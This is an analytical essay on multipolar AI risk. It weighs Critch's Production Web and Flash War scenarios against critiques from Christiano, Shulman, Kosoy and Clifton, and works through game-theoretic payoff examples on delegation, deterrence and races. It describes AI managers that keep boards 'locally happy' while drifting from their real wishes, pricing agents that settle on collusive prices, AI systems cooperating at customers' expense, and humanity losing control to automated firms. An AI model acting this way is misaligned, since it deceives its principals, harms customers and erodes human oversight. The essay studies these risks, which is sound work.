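The complaint that Critch assumes too efficient an economy is also about the strength of the tendency. The reviewer who made it had in mind steps such as every company replacing a job as soon as software can do it, or automated systems taking over from banks that can't keep up. Critch's scenario still works if many companies are slow, since the web needs only one efficient supplier in each industry it depends on. But if people still ran a single bottleneck, such as computer chip manufacturing, they would have a way to stop the web. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these factors. A good start would be to list the industries the web can't do without.

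### Where the proceeds go

Christiano's main objection was about the shareholders. He agreed that competition pushes companies to produce and invest heavily. But he said a company whose software faithfully served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the same trade network and produce about as efficiently as the rest, then pass the proceeds on to its shareholders. He asked when such a company would use its resources against the shareholders' interests, and he called their fate the main mystery of the story. If food and oxygen ran desperately short, he argued, faithful software would work as hard to secure them as the companies do to supply their factories with electricity.

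Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, replied that companies don't reliably benefit their shareholders even today, because they aim to maximise the value of their shares, which can leave shareholders worse off. A company may raise its share price by making customers dependent on it and then exploiting them, and a shareholder who is also a customer may lose more than they gain. It may also destroy a rival that the same people own. If company A becomes $10 million more valuable by wiping out company B, worth $30 million, someone with 1% of each gains $100,000 and loses $300,000. Drexler noted that diversified portfolios typically include competing firms. He considered confusing share value with shareholder benefit "potentially lethal", because it makes people complacent about whether companies serve human interests.

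Lawyers and economists have made similar points without any concept of agent-agnostic processes. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2012) attacked the "dogma" that today's share price is the best measure of shareholder wealth, and blamed it for companies that cut research and delay replacing unsafe equipment. *Companies should maximize shareholder welfare not market value* models a company choosing between a clean option and a more profitable dirty one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dirty option earns 10 and does damage that would cost 5 to repair, while the clean option earns 8. A manager who looks only at profit chooses the dirty option, but shareholders who care about the damage prefer the clean one, because the dirty one would leave them only 5 after repairs.

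Drexler's reply explains how a company can harm its shareholders while its managers, human or automated, follow their instructions exactly, but it does not explain how the story ends. People with valuable shares can sell some to buy food, and high food prices make farming profitable again. Nobody can buy a private atmosphere, but shareholders who own a little of every company bear much of the harm that each company does, so they have a reason to vote for restraint at all of them. For people to starve amid so much production, they must have lost either their shares or their power to make companies obey them, and neither loss follows from giving managers the wrong target.

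Critch himself answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competing boards would let it weaken by dropping their checks on automated managers. He also proposed that the companies drift towards production because they can agree on simple objectives, such as production, but fail to agree on complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. In his account, the parts of each organisation that are best at dealing with outsiders therefore grow until they take it over, though each of their moves looks good for the organisation at the time.

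Christiano asked for a concrete example. If the United States and China both have productive widget industries, he saw no reason why the industries should cooperate better than the countries do. An American company that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them, and charging would also be better for the United States. Critch had in mind deals such as two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less because both would gain. Such deals exist. When one monopoly supplies another, each adds its own markup, and both can often earn more if they agree to lower their markups. But Christiano had the better argument on this point. The owners of both companies would welcome such a deal, so it gives no reason why they would stop receiving the profits.

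### Two failures that the story needs

A week after Critch's post appeared, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar in many ways. He wrote it as part of thinking through what would happen if alignment turned out to be hard. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised both stories for his newsletter, thought they reasonably described one way things could go wrong. In his reading, both stories involve people failing to coordinate and AI systems failing to do what their users want. Critch stresses the first failure and Christiano the second. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that the story would not be very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe.

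If the disaster requires both failures, Critch's two explanations can both be correct. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people fail to coordinate and, if they do, a 50% chance that AI systems are misaligned enough to cause the disaster. The risk is then 20%, and halving either number brings it down to 10%. It is more useful to work on whichever number is easier to reduce. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, though he thought the choice mattered less than which problem a given researcher found more interesting. Critch welcomed that last point and said he wanted people to work on both.

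However, the two numbers may be linked. Companies in a hurry may accept worse alignment, and if they do, reducing competition would lower both numbers. This is a better argument for Critch's remedy than the similarity of his three endings.

Critch's agreement with Shah also affects whether the outcome is robust to a change of motives. Humanity dies out whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether the banks are bypassed or automated. But that ending is not very plausible if the companies run on software that reliably does what its users want. To defend the claim that the process is robust to that change, Critch has to show that competition would stop companies from using such software or lead their boards to give it instructions that every board regrets.

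## Faithful AI managers under boards that compete

Critch described such instructions in the comments on his post, after Paul Christiano asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't discuss with its board where things were heading. In Critch's example, the chief executive is an AI system that at first meets regularly with its board, and the directors' corrections help it serve them better than it would on its own. Later they decide that the meetings slow the company down, and they tell it to act without them more and more often. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to make a deal. Critch names antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

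The AI systems follow orders throughout, and the directors know what they are giving up. If the example is sound, making each system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent this kind of failure.

### What faithful delegation leaves unchanged

Game theory gives a simple reason why faithful AI managers might not leave competing boards better off. In the game of the two firms, each gets 3 points if both keep their checks and 2 if both skip them, while a firm that skips alone gets 4 and its rival gets 1. Each firm therefore scores higher by skipping, whatever its rival does. A faithful AI manager would skip the checks, just as its board would, so both boards would still end up with 2.

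The argument works for any game in which the delegates have the same options as their principals. If a delegate values every outcome as its principal does, its best reply to anything the others might do is also its principal's best reply. The delegates' game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the principals' game.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops this into a general theory. In a delegation game, each principal hands all decisions to one AI agent, and the agents then play against each other. In the paper's opening example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each of them by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If both cars are faithful, valuing the trip exactly as their passengers do, each takes the motorway whatever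 the other does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other car is there and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. Both passengers then get 3, but they would average 4 if the cars took turns using the motorway while the other took the beach road.

Sourbut and colleagues measure four things on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the two firms' scores when faithful, competent managers skip the checks.

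| Measure | What a score of 1 means | The two firms |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | The agent has the same preferences as its principal | 1 |
| Individual capability | The agent makes the best possible reply to the others | 1 |
| Collective alignment | All the agents have the same preferences | about 0.05 |
| Collective capability | The agents cooperate as well as their individual skills allow | 0 |

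They rescale the agent's and the principal's payoffs to the same average and spread, so that only real differences in preference remain, and then measure the distance between the two sets. Collective capability is the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best average payoff that the agents close. For the two firms, that gap runs from 2 to 3, so if their managers averaged 2.5, they would score one half.

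Sourbut and colleagues prove that agents with perfect scores on the first two measures, faithfulness and competence, can still have a single equilibrium in which they lose almost the whole range between the best and worst payoffs. For example, suppose two firms each get 101 if both keep their checks and 1 if both skip them, while a firm that skips alone gets 102 and its rival gets 0. Each firm gains one point by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and each ends up 100 points worse off than if both had kept their checks.

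Similar preferences don't guarantee a good result either. Suppose two firms each test their AI for between 2 and 100 weeks. Each gets a point for every week until one stops, and the firm that stops first takes 2 points from the other. If both test for 100 weeks, each gets 100 points. But a firm that stops after 99 gets 101, its rival would then do best to stop after 98, and the only equilibrium is for both to stop after 2 weeks. Each firm then gets 2 points instead of 100, even though they want almost the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such cases exist however close collective alignment comes to 1.

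Their main theorem sets an upper limit on how far the principals' average payoff can fall below the best available. The limit is the sum of terms for misalignment, incompetence and failure to cooperate, plus a correction for agents that give their principals' interests unequal weight. For the two firms, every term is zero except the one for cooperation, which equals one point times the shortfall in collective capability. In simulations with small random games, raising any of the four measures raised the principals' average payoff. Alignment mattered more than capability in these simulations, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games.

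These results establish that alignment and cooperation are different, but not how often one occurs without the other. Sourbut and colleagues show that any three of the measures can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value, but they show only that such games are possible, not that they are likely. They also define collective capability by the result the agents achieve, whether through promises, norms or institutions, so a low score doesn't explain why the agents failed.

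None of the proofs relies on the concept of an agent-agnostic process. The measure of collective capability is based on the "price of anarchy", a standard comparison between the best outcome and the worst equilibrium. The theorems therefore support Critch's view that aligning each system is not enough, but they also support critics who think economics already had the tools to show this.

### Choosing which agent to send

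The boards in Critch's example make their crucial choice, how closely to supervise their AI managers, before the managers do any business. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, study this earlier stage as a separate game. In their first example, two parties choose AI models to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. Strong models increase the gains to be shared, and the tool shifts bargaining power to the party that has it.

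With their figures, the first party always does better with the cheap model, and the second always does better with the cheap model and the tool, so they end up with 3.90 each. With two strong models and no tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23.

One remedy is for the platform to ban the tool. Both parties would then choose cheap models and get 4.62 and 3.85, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party would lose 0.05 and so have reason to oppose the ban, but the first would gain 0.72 and could easily compensate the second.

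Another remedy, a mediator's promise of payment, can sometimes cost nothing. Suppose two parties must choose between ordinary language and a structured format for their agents' negotiations. They get 5 and 3 respectively if both use ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both use the structured format, and −2 each if their choices differ. A mediator promises a bonus of 8 to any party that uses ordinary language when the other doesn't. Each party now does best by using ordinary language, whatever the other does, so both use it and the mediator pays nothing.

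This works because both using ordinary language was already an equilibrium. Both firms keeping their checks is not an equilibrium, so a mediator who relied on rewards would have to keep paying each firm more than a point not to skip them. A fine for skipping would cost the mediator nothing. It therefore matters whether a bad outcome is the only equilibrium or one of several.

### Faithful systems that tip the balance

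Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, focus mainly on cases with several equilibria. They argue that developers train and test AI systems against a world that doesn't react, although people, institutions and other AI systems do react once a system is in use. In their opening scenario, rival booking systems in San Francisco make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants' systems overbook in response. Every system does its job, but hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants.

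They define "equilibrium selection risk" as the welfare lost when a new system moves a society from one stable state to a worse one, and argue that a perfectly aligned system can cause such a move without taking any misaligned action. For example, suppose customers punish whichever of the two firms skips its checks alone, so that it gets 2.5 instead of 4. It is now an equilibrium for both firms to keep their checks, because 3 is more than 2.5, and also for both to skip them, because 2 is more than 1. If a faithful manager puts the chance that its rival keeps the checks at *p*, keeping them is worth 1 + 2*p* on average and skipping them is worth 2 + 0.5*p*, so it keeps them only if *p* is above two thirds. A rumour that the rival has bought faster software could push *p* below two thirds and leave both boards with 2.

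Such an outcome fits Critch's definition less well than the original dilemma does, because it depends on where the firms start and what they expect. It is also easier to prevent, because credible reassurance would be enough without fines.

The real cases that Trivedi and colleagues cite are less convincing than their theory. They write of systems perfectly aligned with a specification, but a specification can be wrong. A recommendation algorithm that divides people politically while maximising the time they spend on a site may be doing what its designers specified but not what its users want. Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more than a competitive market would allow serve the sellers who use them and harm customers. In neither case do faithful agents make all their principals worse off. The Flash Crash, a sudden fall in American share prices in 2010, comes closer, since an unstable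 market can hurt the clients of the automated traders that destabilise it.

### Whether the boards' problem is ordinary misalignment

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Critch's stories describe the usual kind of misalignment, because the management software does not pursue the goals of its users or owners. Critch asked for one decision in the stories that showed a system was highly misaligned with its user, and offered to explain how that decision could happen even with high alignment.

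Critch described the automated chief executive as aligned enough to keep the board "locally happy" with its decisions, given the competition. Christiano disagreed, replying that keeping someone locally happy while drifting away from what they really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". In his view, the systems in the story could do something much better for their principals, and know this, but don't care. He accepted that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining.

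Whether he is right about the check-ins depends on why the boards lose when both give up check-ins. Two explanations fit the firms' payoffs. In the first, a firm that skips check-ins is faster and takes 2 points of business from a slower rival, but it loses 1 point because its manager serves it less well when decisions go unchecked. A firm that skips alone gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and its rival gets 3 − 2 = 1. If both skip, neither is faster, and each gets 3 − 1 = 2. In the second explanation, the managers make no mistakes. Skipping raises a firm's payoff by 1 point and lowers its rival's by 2, perhaps because factories that never pause for an inspection drain a river that both firms use. The payoffs are again 4, 1 and 2.

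Perfect alignment would solve the first problem but not the second. If unchecked decisions did no harm, two firms that both skipped their checks would be equally fast and get 3 each, the same as with the checks. Perfectly faithful managers would still drain the river, and the boards would still get 2. The theorems about delegation apply to the river case. Critch's check-ins belong with the first explanation, because directors have to correct a manager only if it would otherwise go wrong. Christiano is therefore right that the example depends on misalignment.

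But competition determines how much misalignment the boards tolerate. If unchecked decisions lose a firm *c* points, skipping the checks gains it 2 − *c* points, whatever its rival does.

| Cost of unchecked decisions, *c* | Gain from skipping | What both boards do | What each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.5 | Keep the checks | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Skip them | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | Skip them | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | Skip them | 3 |

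A firm without a rival would keep its checks whenever an unchecked manager's cost is above zero, because it has no competitor to get ahead of. Two rivals drop their checks once that cost falls below 2. Better alignment can therefore make both boards worse off at first. If the cost falls from 2.5 to 1.5, for example, the manager becomes just reliable enough that both boards stop checking it. Critch similarly expected companies to deploy a system once it was reliable enough to protect their competitive position, well before it was reliable enough for an economy that keeps humans in existence.

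*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* cites a related case from Katja Grace, who has written about how misuse and misalignment overlap. In it, a man named Bob uses AI systems that give him a great business but take the future for themselves. According to Grace, this outcome required both a misaligned AI and a Bob willing to make the trade. The boards are in a similar position but, unlike Bob, are not content with their bargain.

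Critch also thought an additional researcher would do more good by working on bargaining between companies than on alignment, because technology companies want their systems to do what they are told. The payoffs give him some support. If both firms are skipping their checks and one board reduces its own *c* from 1 to 0.5, it keeps the whole half point, so it has good reason to fund the work, whereas a deal to restore the checks needs the rival's consent. But a strong incentive to solve a problem doesn't ensure that anyone solves it in time. Christiano answered that the companies in Critch's own story are trying to make their systems do what they want, and failing.

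### Letting the AI systems make the bargain

Kosoy granted that AI systems aligned with different users might interact wastefully, and that designers might be able to prevent this. But she argued that if single-agent alignment works, people can ask their aligned systems to design cooperative ones. She added that uncooperative systems have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they see even a small chance that their peers will do the same. She thought it plausible that cooperation could reduce to "just" solving single-agent alignment, though she wanted more research on it.

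We can check her argument about small chances against the same payoffs. Suppose a manager keeps the checks only if it can confirm that its rival follows the same policy, and otherwise skips them. It gets 2 against an ordinary rival, the same as it would without the policy, and 3 against a rival that shares the policy. If the chance of meeting such a rival is *q*, the policy gains *q* points on average, so any chance above zero makes it worth adopting if adopting it doesn't itself lower the payoff.

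This gain shrinks if some rivals are impostors, which pass the inspection and then skip the checks. Meeting one leaves the cooperative manager with 1 instead of 2. If the chance of meeting an impostor is *f*, the average gain falls to *q* − *f*, which is negative when impostors are more common than honest partners. Kosoy's argument therefore depends on AI systems being able to verify one another's policies. Critch had recommended research on transparency and on how AI systems interact, so on this point the two disagree less about what is needed than about whether people or AI systems should work it out.

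In line with Kosoy's view, Sourbut and colleagues write that there is nothing to do but defect in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that agents with better ways of cooperating would not be in one. Trivedi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that greater capability won't settle the matter, because agents that model each other have to model each other's models, without end. They also cite experiments in which language models defected and retaliated unforgivingly in repeated dilemmas. Those experiments are only weak evidence against Kosoy, because they date from 2025 or earlier and her argument is about more capable systems that can redesign themselves.

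A larger difficulty is that agents can cooperate well at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues also report that pricing agents built on language models have settled on high prices without any instruction to collude. Managers that could make binding deals for their boards might restore the checks, or they might form a cartel, and both would count as success if only the boards' payoffs mattered. The antitrust law that impedes Critch's bargain exists to prevent such cartels.

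### Alignment by degree

Christiano and Critch disagreed partly because they used the word "aligned" differently. Christiano mostly asked whether a system is aligned or not. Critch treated alignment as a quantity, or as a process that increases that quantity, and considered it unsafe to treat a number very close to 1 as exactly 1. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

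Read as a probability, the calculation assumes that a company makes a million decisions, that each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, and that a single failure is fatal. If one hidden flaw instead made the decisions all good or all bad together, the chance of success would still be 99.99%. If failures were independent but each wasted only what was at stake in that decision, about 100 of the million decisions would fail and the company might not notice. The calculation doesn't include the number of rivals, so a monopoly would face the same odds.

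Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, agents that always make their best reply get the ideal result, while agents that fall slightly short can end up with almost the worst. They add that many other games are much more forgiving. In their main theorem, by contrast, the loss from misalignment itself grows at most in proportion to the misalignment. The theorem measures preferences over complete outcomes, so a system that scores 0.9999 prefers nearly the same future as its principal. Critch's figure applies to single decisions, whose errors can build up into a future that the principal would hate. Christiano's test is closer to the theorem's measure, since he asks whether the system would hand back what it controls when its owner wants it.

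Critch considered the possibility that tiny errors would not build up, because systems that are aligned well enough might correct their remaining faults and converge on perfect alignment, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature. He doubted that this would work unless the systems started very close to perfect. He also doubted that it would work regardless of how other parties bargained.

Check-ins do the same job manually, and competition can affect how often boards hold them. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99% of the match between the manager's aims and the board's, and each check-in restores the match completely. With a check-in every 100 decisions, the match never falls below about 99%. Without check-ins, it falls to about 90% after 1,000 decisions and 37% after 10,000. A board that checks in less often to keep up with its rivals is therefore choosing a less aligned manager, even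 though the software is the same.

### Whether constant oversight can last

Another commenter suspected that Critch and Christiano had different kinds of check-ins in mind. If a small team can correct a system within a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Critch expected check-ins to stay fairly easy but become uncompetitive anyway, while Christiano expected them to become much harder as AI improved.

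Sammy Martin, who has written about scenarios of AI takeover, thought the crux might be whether safety through "Constant Vigilance" is possible. He had in mind systems that honestly pursue a slightly wrong goal, such as a complicated measure of profit or approval. Good institutions, close monitoring and weaker competition might keep such systems in check for a long time without anyone fixing the goal. In Martin's reading, Critch thinks this is sometimes the more realistic course, which is why he finds the agent-agnostic view useful, while Christiano thinks it is basically always easier to fix the original misalignment. Martin took Christiano's own failure story as a counterexample to lasting vigilance, since people in it try constant oversight, which works for a while and then fails catastrophically. (Carl Shulman's objection in the same thread was that governments with truthful AI advisers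 would step in.)

The drift calculation makes Martin's question more specific. If AI managers come to make ten times as many decisions a week, boards must check them ten times as often to hold the same standard, or use other software that itself needs checking. A rule that limits how many decisions a manager may take between check-ins would stop companies from competing by lengthening the interval, whichever company was tempted first. But the rule can work only if directors can recognise drift. A manager that keeps its board locally happy would pass every inspection, however frequent, and would need the fix Christiano proposes.

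## An automated war, and whether truthful AI advisers would prevent it

Check-ins help only if there is time to hold them, and there is none in the Flash War, one of the short, fast stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, and each hopes to deter an attack. In version 1a, each country sets its system to respond automatically to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In version 1b, the systems only report to teams of human delegates, whose governments have publicly ordered them to retaliate in the same way. Country A's system malfunctions in this version too and misinforms one of the teams, and everyone dies.

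Critch identifies "the deterrence of major threats with major threats" as the process common to the first version, where machines take the fatal step, and the second, where people do. He accepts that the war is also an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But he counts the threats as a cause too, since a false alarm can kill everyone only because both countries have threatened annihilation. He adds that a slow war would give peacemakers more chances, though it could still end in extinction if both sides reluctantly kept building deadlier robots.

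### Deterrence with and without the new label

In the standard account of deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because it expects to lose more from the retaliation than it could gain. But it may doubt that the other side would retaliate, since a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the attacker's. An automatic system removes this doubt, and public orders to delegates reduce it. However, both work by making retaliation hard to call off, which increases the danger from a false alarm.

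On this account, the Flash War differs from the Production Web, where competitive pressure pushes the automated companies towards the bad outcome at every step. In the Flash War, the feedback in deterrence pushes towards peace, and war comes only when that feedback acts on a false signal. The process leads to war only in the sense that a small yearly risk adds up over time.

How fast the risk adds up depends on who decides. Suppose, with invented figures, that each country's system has a 1% chance each year of reporting an attack that isn't happening, and that human delegates recognise nine out of ten of these false alarms.

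| Who decides whether to retaliate | Chance of an accidental war within 50 years |
|---|---|
| Machines in both countries | 63% |
| People in one country, machines in the other | 42% |
| People in both countries | 10% |

Both versions of the story end the same way because Critch wrote the delegates without doubts. In 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Sammy Martin argued in the comments on Critch's post that the large number of nuclear near misses implies a strong pressure away from the worst outcomes. If each of ten near misses had a 50% chance of becoming a war, the chance of avoiding war all ten times would be about one in a thousand. So the Flash War is a poor example of a process that runs the same way whichever agents carry it out.

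Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had already shifted attention from the malfunction to the relationship between the countries. They argue that people who sort AI risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to turn defensive decisions into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.)

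Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example doesn't need a malfunction either. Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and hit back. AI that tracks submarines and hidden missiles could put those forces at risk, so in a crisis even a country with purely defensive aims might escalate first for fear of losing them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such dangers structural. They assume that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. By this test the Flash War is only partly structural, since in the table one country can remove a third of the risk by putting people in charge.

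The two also propose changing everybody's behaviour together through institutions such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They say this requires a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations.

Critch complained that this work says little about control loops, but he doesn't describe the loop that keeps the threats in place in his own story. The loop could be that a country that gives up its threat invites attack, so it has reason to threaten again. Game theorists mean the same thing when they call mutual deterrence an equilibrium. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone describe the avalanche perspective as essentially the same idea as Critch's. They treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, so they see no sense in asking what proportion of AI risk is structural.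 Clarke later thought that the classification mostly added a confusing abstraction, and preferred to say that harm can come from malice, incompetence or incentives, and often from all three. The Flash War has a faulty detector and a strong incentive to threaten, and the new label adds nothing for a reader who knows both.

### Governments that know they would die

Carl Shulman, who has written on the risks of advanced AI, objected in the comments to all of these stories, economic and military. He pointed out that power is concentrated. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear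 weapons.

Shulman then added AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie blatantly to their own governments about a coming extermination. Such advisers would tell leaders that conflict or unregulated AI havens could kill everyone, including them. They would also help a government detect and suppress an AI company that tried to overthrow it. Internationally, the governments that mattered would be few enough to strike a bargain, and strong enough to make large sacrifices for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. He therefore thought good single-agent alignment "basically blocks" the scenarios. He granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

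A fourth version of the Production Web is a hard test for these advisers. In it, automated trading organisations spread through the economy within months. They build free houses and farms, run anonymous news sites that praise them, and give homeowners cars and yachts to head off opposition. Some officials worry, but governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic because the organisations seem to do so much good. Leaders in this position lack information more than motivation, so they need a truthful adviser.

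Critch imagined a slower drift that might escape notice, in which a faction within one of two competing cultures comes to care more about efficiency than about human values. The shift is too subtle to make the leaders of both cultures meet and regulate it. Such a shift would more easily escape the attention of leaders who watch for sudden threats than of leaders whose advisers project trends and volunteer bad news.

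He also put the chance that a race to the bottom between cultures ends in human extinction this century at at least 10%, and asked Shulman for his own estimate. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both figures had fallen over the previous three years, because computer scientists had begun to discuss the dangers more openly and governments were pressing the industry. Shulman didn't give a figure. He agreed that software from several companies or countries might rebel together, and that competition was the main reason why anyone would give badly aligned systems so much freedom. He claimed that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, which is compatible with a 10% chance of disaster in a world that doesn't achieve it.

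Critch later became far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he estimates a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities and dies out as a result. He adds 50% for a gradual surrender of control that ends the same way, which leaves 15% for survival. One reason is that he expects 1% to 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines and, with AI systems that obey them, to gain power as it proceeds. Warning these people that they will die would achieve little, so this explanation is a better answer to Shulman than the subtle drift. But it makes the disaster depend on what particular people want, which fits badly with a process that is supposed to run regardless of who takes part. It also does not explain why governments that wanted to survive would let such people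 continue.

Shulman said that AI would undermine his argument if it enabled tiny firms and countries to match the great powers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the great powers could stop them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) similarly warns that if AI systems that obey their owners can also improve themselves, they may spread until one owner causes a catastrophe. Someone with an early lead could prevent this by stopping all the others, but might not dare to, even after a truthful AI had explained the consequences. A government would be more likely to try, but its attempt would also be more likely to start a nuclear war.

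### Well-meaning systems that bargain badly

Jesse Clifton, in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, offered Shulman a version of the Flash War without reckless leaders or badly misaligned AI. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are extremely competent at making them. The systems commit to retaliating at the slightest provocation. They tell their leaders about these commitments and persuade them, in good faith, that this is the best strategy and will not end in catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments, and the leaders either can't intervene because the war moves too fast or decide that their best chance is to leave it to the systems. The systems fight on, unsure of each other's resolve, until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

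Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. An AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction should not be terrible at forecasting the danger. Bargaining might still break down and destroy both sides, he said, but on average this shouldn't come as much of a surprise, because the AI should be giving calibrated forecasts of it. (A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.)

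Clifton answered that leaders may judge competence badly. They may see that a system outperforms people in many fields and assume it does so in war, and competition may pressure them to skip a proper investigation. Governments have delegated to overconfident military bureaucracies before. If leaders did judge correctly, it might be because AI cooperation researchers had already given them simulations and other tools for testing their systems. The power to take back control is also little use to leaders if, once the fighting starts, they believe they would lose by using it.

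The two agree on more than they seem to, because a war between capable opponents is already puzzling. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, country A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 60 from a war and B can expect 20, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 60 and 80. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on the political scientist James Fearon's work to explain why rational opponents might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons not to reveal it, they may be unable to make binding promises, or they may miscoordinate, for instance by committing themselves to incompatible demands.

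In the example, private information prevents a deal if A thinks its chance of winning is 90% and B thinks its own is 50%. A then wants at least 80 and B at least 40, but there is only 100 to share. Truthful advisers would help if they had the same evidence, but each knows its own side's secrets better. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI makes such failures more likely in a conflict between AI and humans, because its capabilities are hard to measure and its workings are hard to interpret. Rival governments would have the same trouble assessing each other's AI.

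The hair-trigger commitments are a case of miscoordination. Suppose that in a crisis each side can stand firm or yield. If one side stands firm and the other yields, the first gains 1 and the second loses 1. If both yield, nothing changes, and if both stand firm, each loses 100. Standing firm is the better choice only if the chance that the other side yields is above 99%. If both advisers put that chance at 99.5%, both sides stand firm and are ruined. Clifton points out that no Nash equilibrium describes a war of this kind, since in equilibrium each side knows the other's strategy. Equilibrium analysis does miss something here, but an ordinary calculation of expected gains from mistaken beliefs explains the war without assuming that the agents are interchangeable.

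The same numbers support Shulman up to a point. If one side's adviser is calibrated, the other side will stand firm in only one out of 200 crises in which the adviser gives that forecast, so war can't be the usual result. But there would still be a 39% chance of at least one war in 100 such crises, even though standing firm looked right every time. Leaders who would lose 10,000 points in a war instead of 100 should yield unless the chance that the other side yields is above 99.99%. Nobody could check such a precise forecast without thousands of nuclear crises to compare it with, which is a good reason to share Clifton's doubt that leaders could tell a competent adviser from one that is merely confident.

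Shulman was also sceptical of technical research on how several AI systems learn to interact. Like Kosoy, he thought aligned systems could do this research themselves, and he expected the more important coordination problems to arise earlier, between the people developing them. Clifton warns that early systems may be able to start a devastating war before they can build successors bound to honour a treaty or let rivals inspect copies of them. Tools that make promises more credible also make threats more credible, so they are not safe by default.

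### How many actors keep a race going

Shulman thought leaders would be about as motivated to stop a race as they are to avoid nuclear destruction, and much more motivated than they are to slow climate change. A simple model with invented figures shows why the difference matters. Suppose *n* equally large actors each decide whether to cut a safeguard on their AI. An actor that cuts its safeguard gains 1% of what it has and spends it straight away. If all of them cut, the chance that everyone loses everything rises by 50 percentage points, and each actor adds an equal share of that rise. Cutting therefore pays only if

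0.01 > 0.5/*n*, which means that *n* > 50.

With 5 actors, cutting would expose each to a 10% risk of losing everything in return for a 1% gain, so none of them cuts. With 200, each adds a quarter of a percentage point to its own risk by cutting, so all of them cut and together they face the full 50 points. As with the 1,000 automating companies, the more actors there are, the less of the harm falls on the one who decides. AI delegates that faithfully represented these actors would make the same choices.

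In both cases each actor can gain 1% by cutting, so "competitive pressure" describes them equally well, but only the larger group races. The agent-agnostic description doesn't identify the group size at which racing stops. The model also provides a remedy, since 200 actors would stop cutting if they formed 10 blocs, each with a single policy. The model also explains why Shulman worried about tiny firms and countries catching up.

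Its result depends on its assumptions, starting with what the actors know about the risk. If they believe the risk rises by 5 points when it actually rises by 50, any group of more than 5 will race. By correcting this belief, truthful advisers could stop a race among 20 mistaken actors, but not one among 200 who already know the truth.

The model also assumes that every cut adds the same amount of danger. If everyone's safety instead depends on the weakest safeguard, the first cut adds all 50 points and later cuts add nothing. Nobody then wants to cut first, however many actors there are, but once somebody has, the rest gain by following. This is closer to what Critch describes, since it hardly matters who starts, and the great powers would have to police everyone to prevent the first cut.

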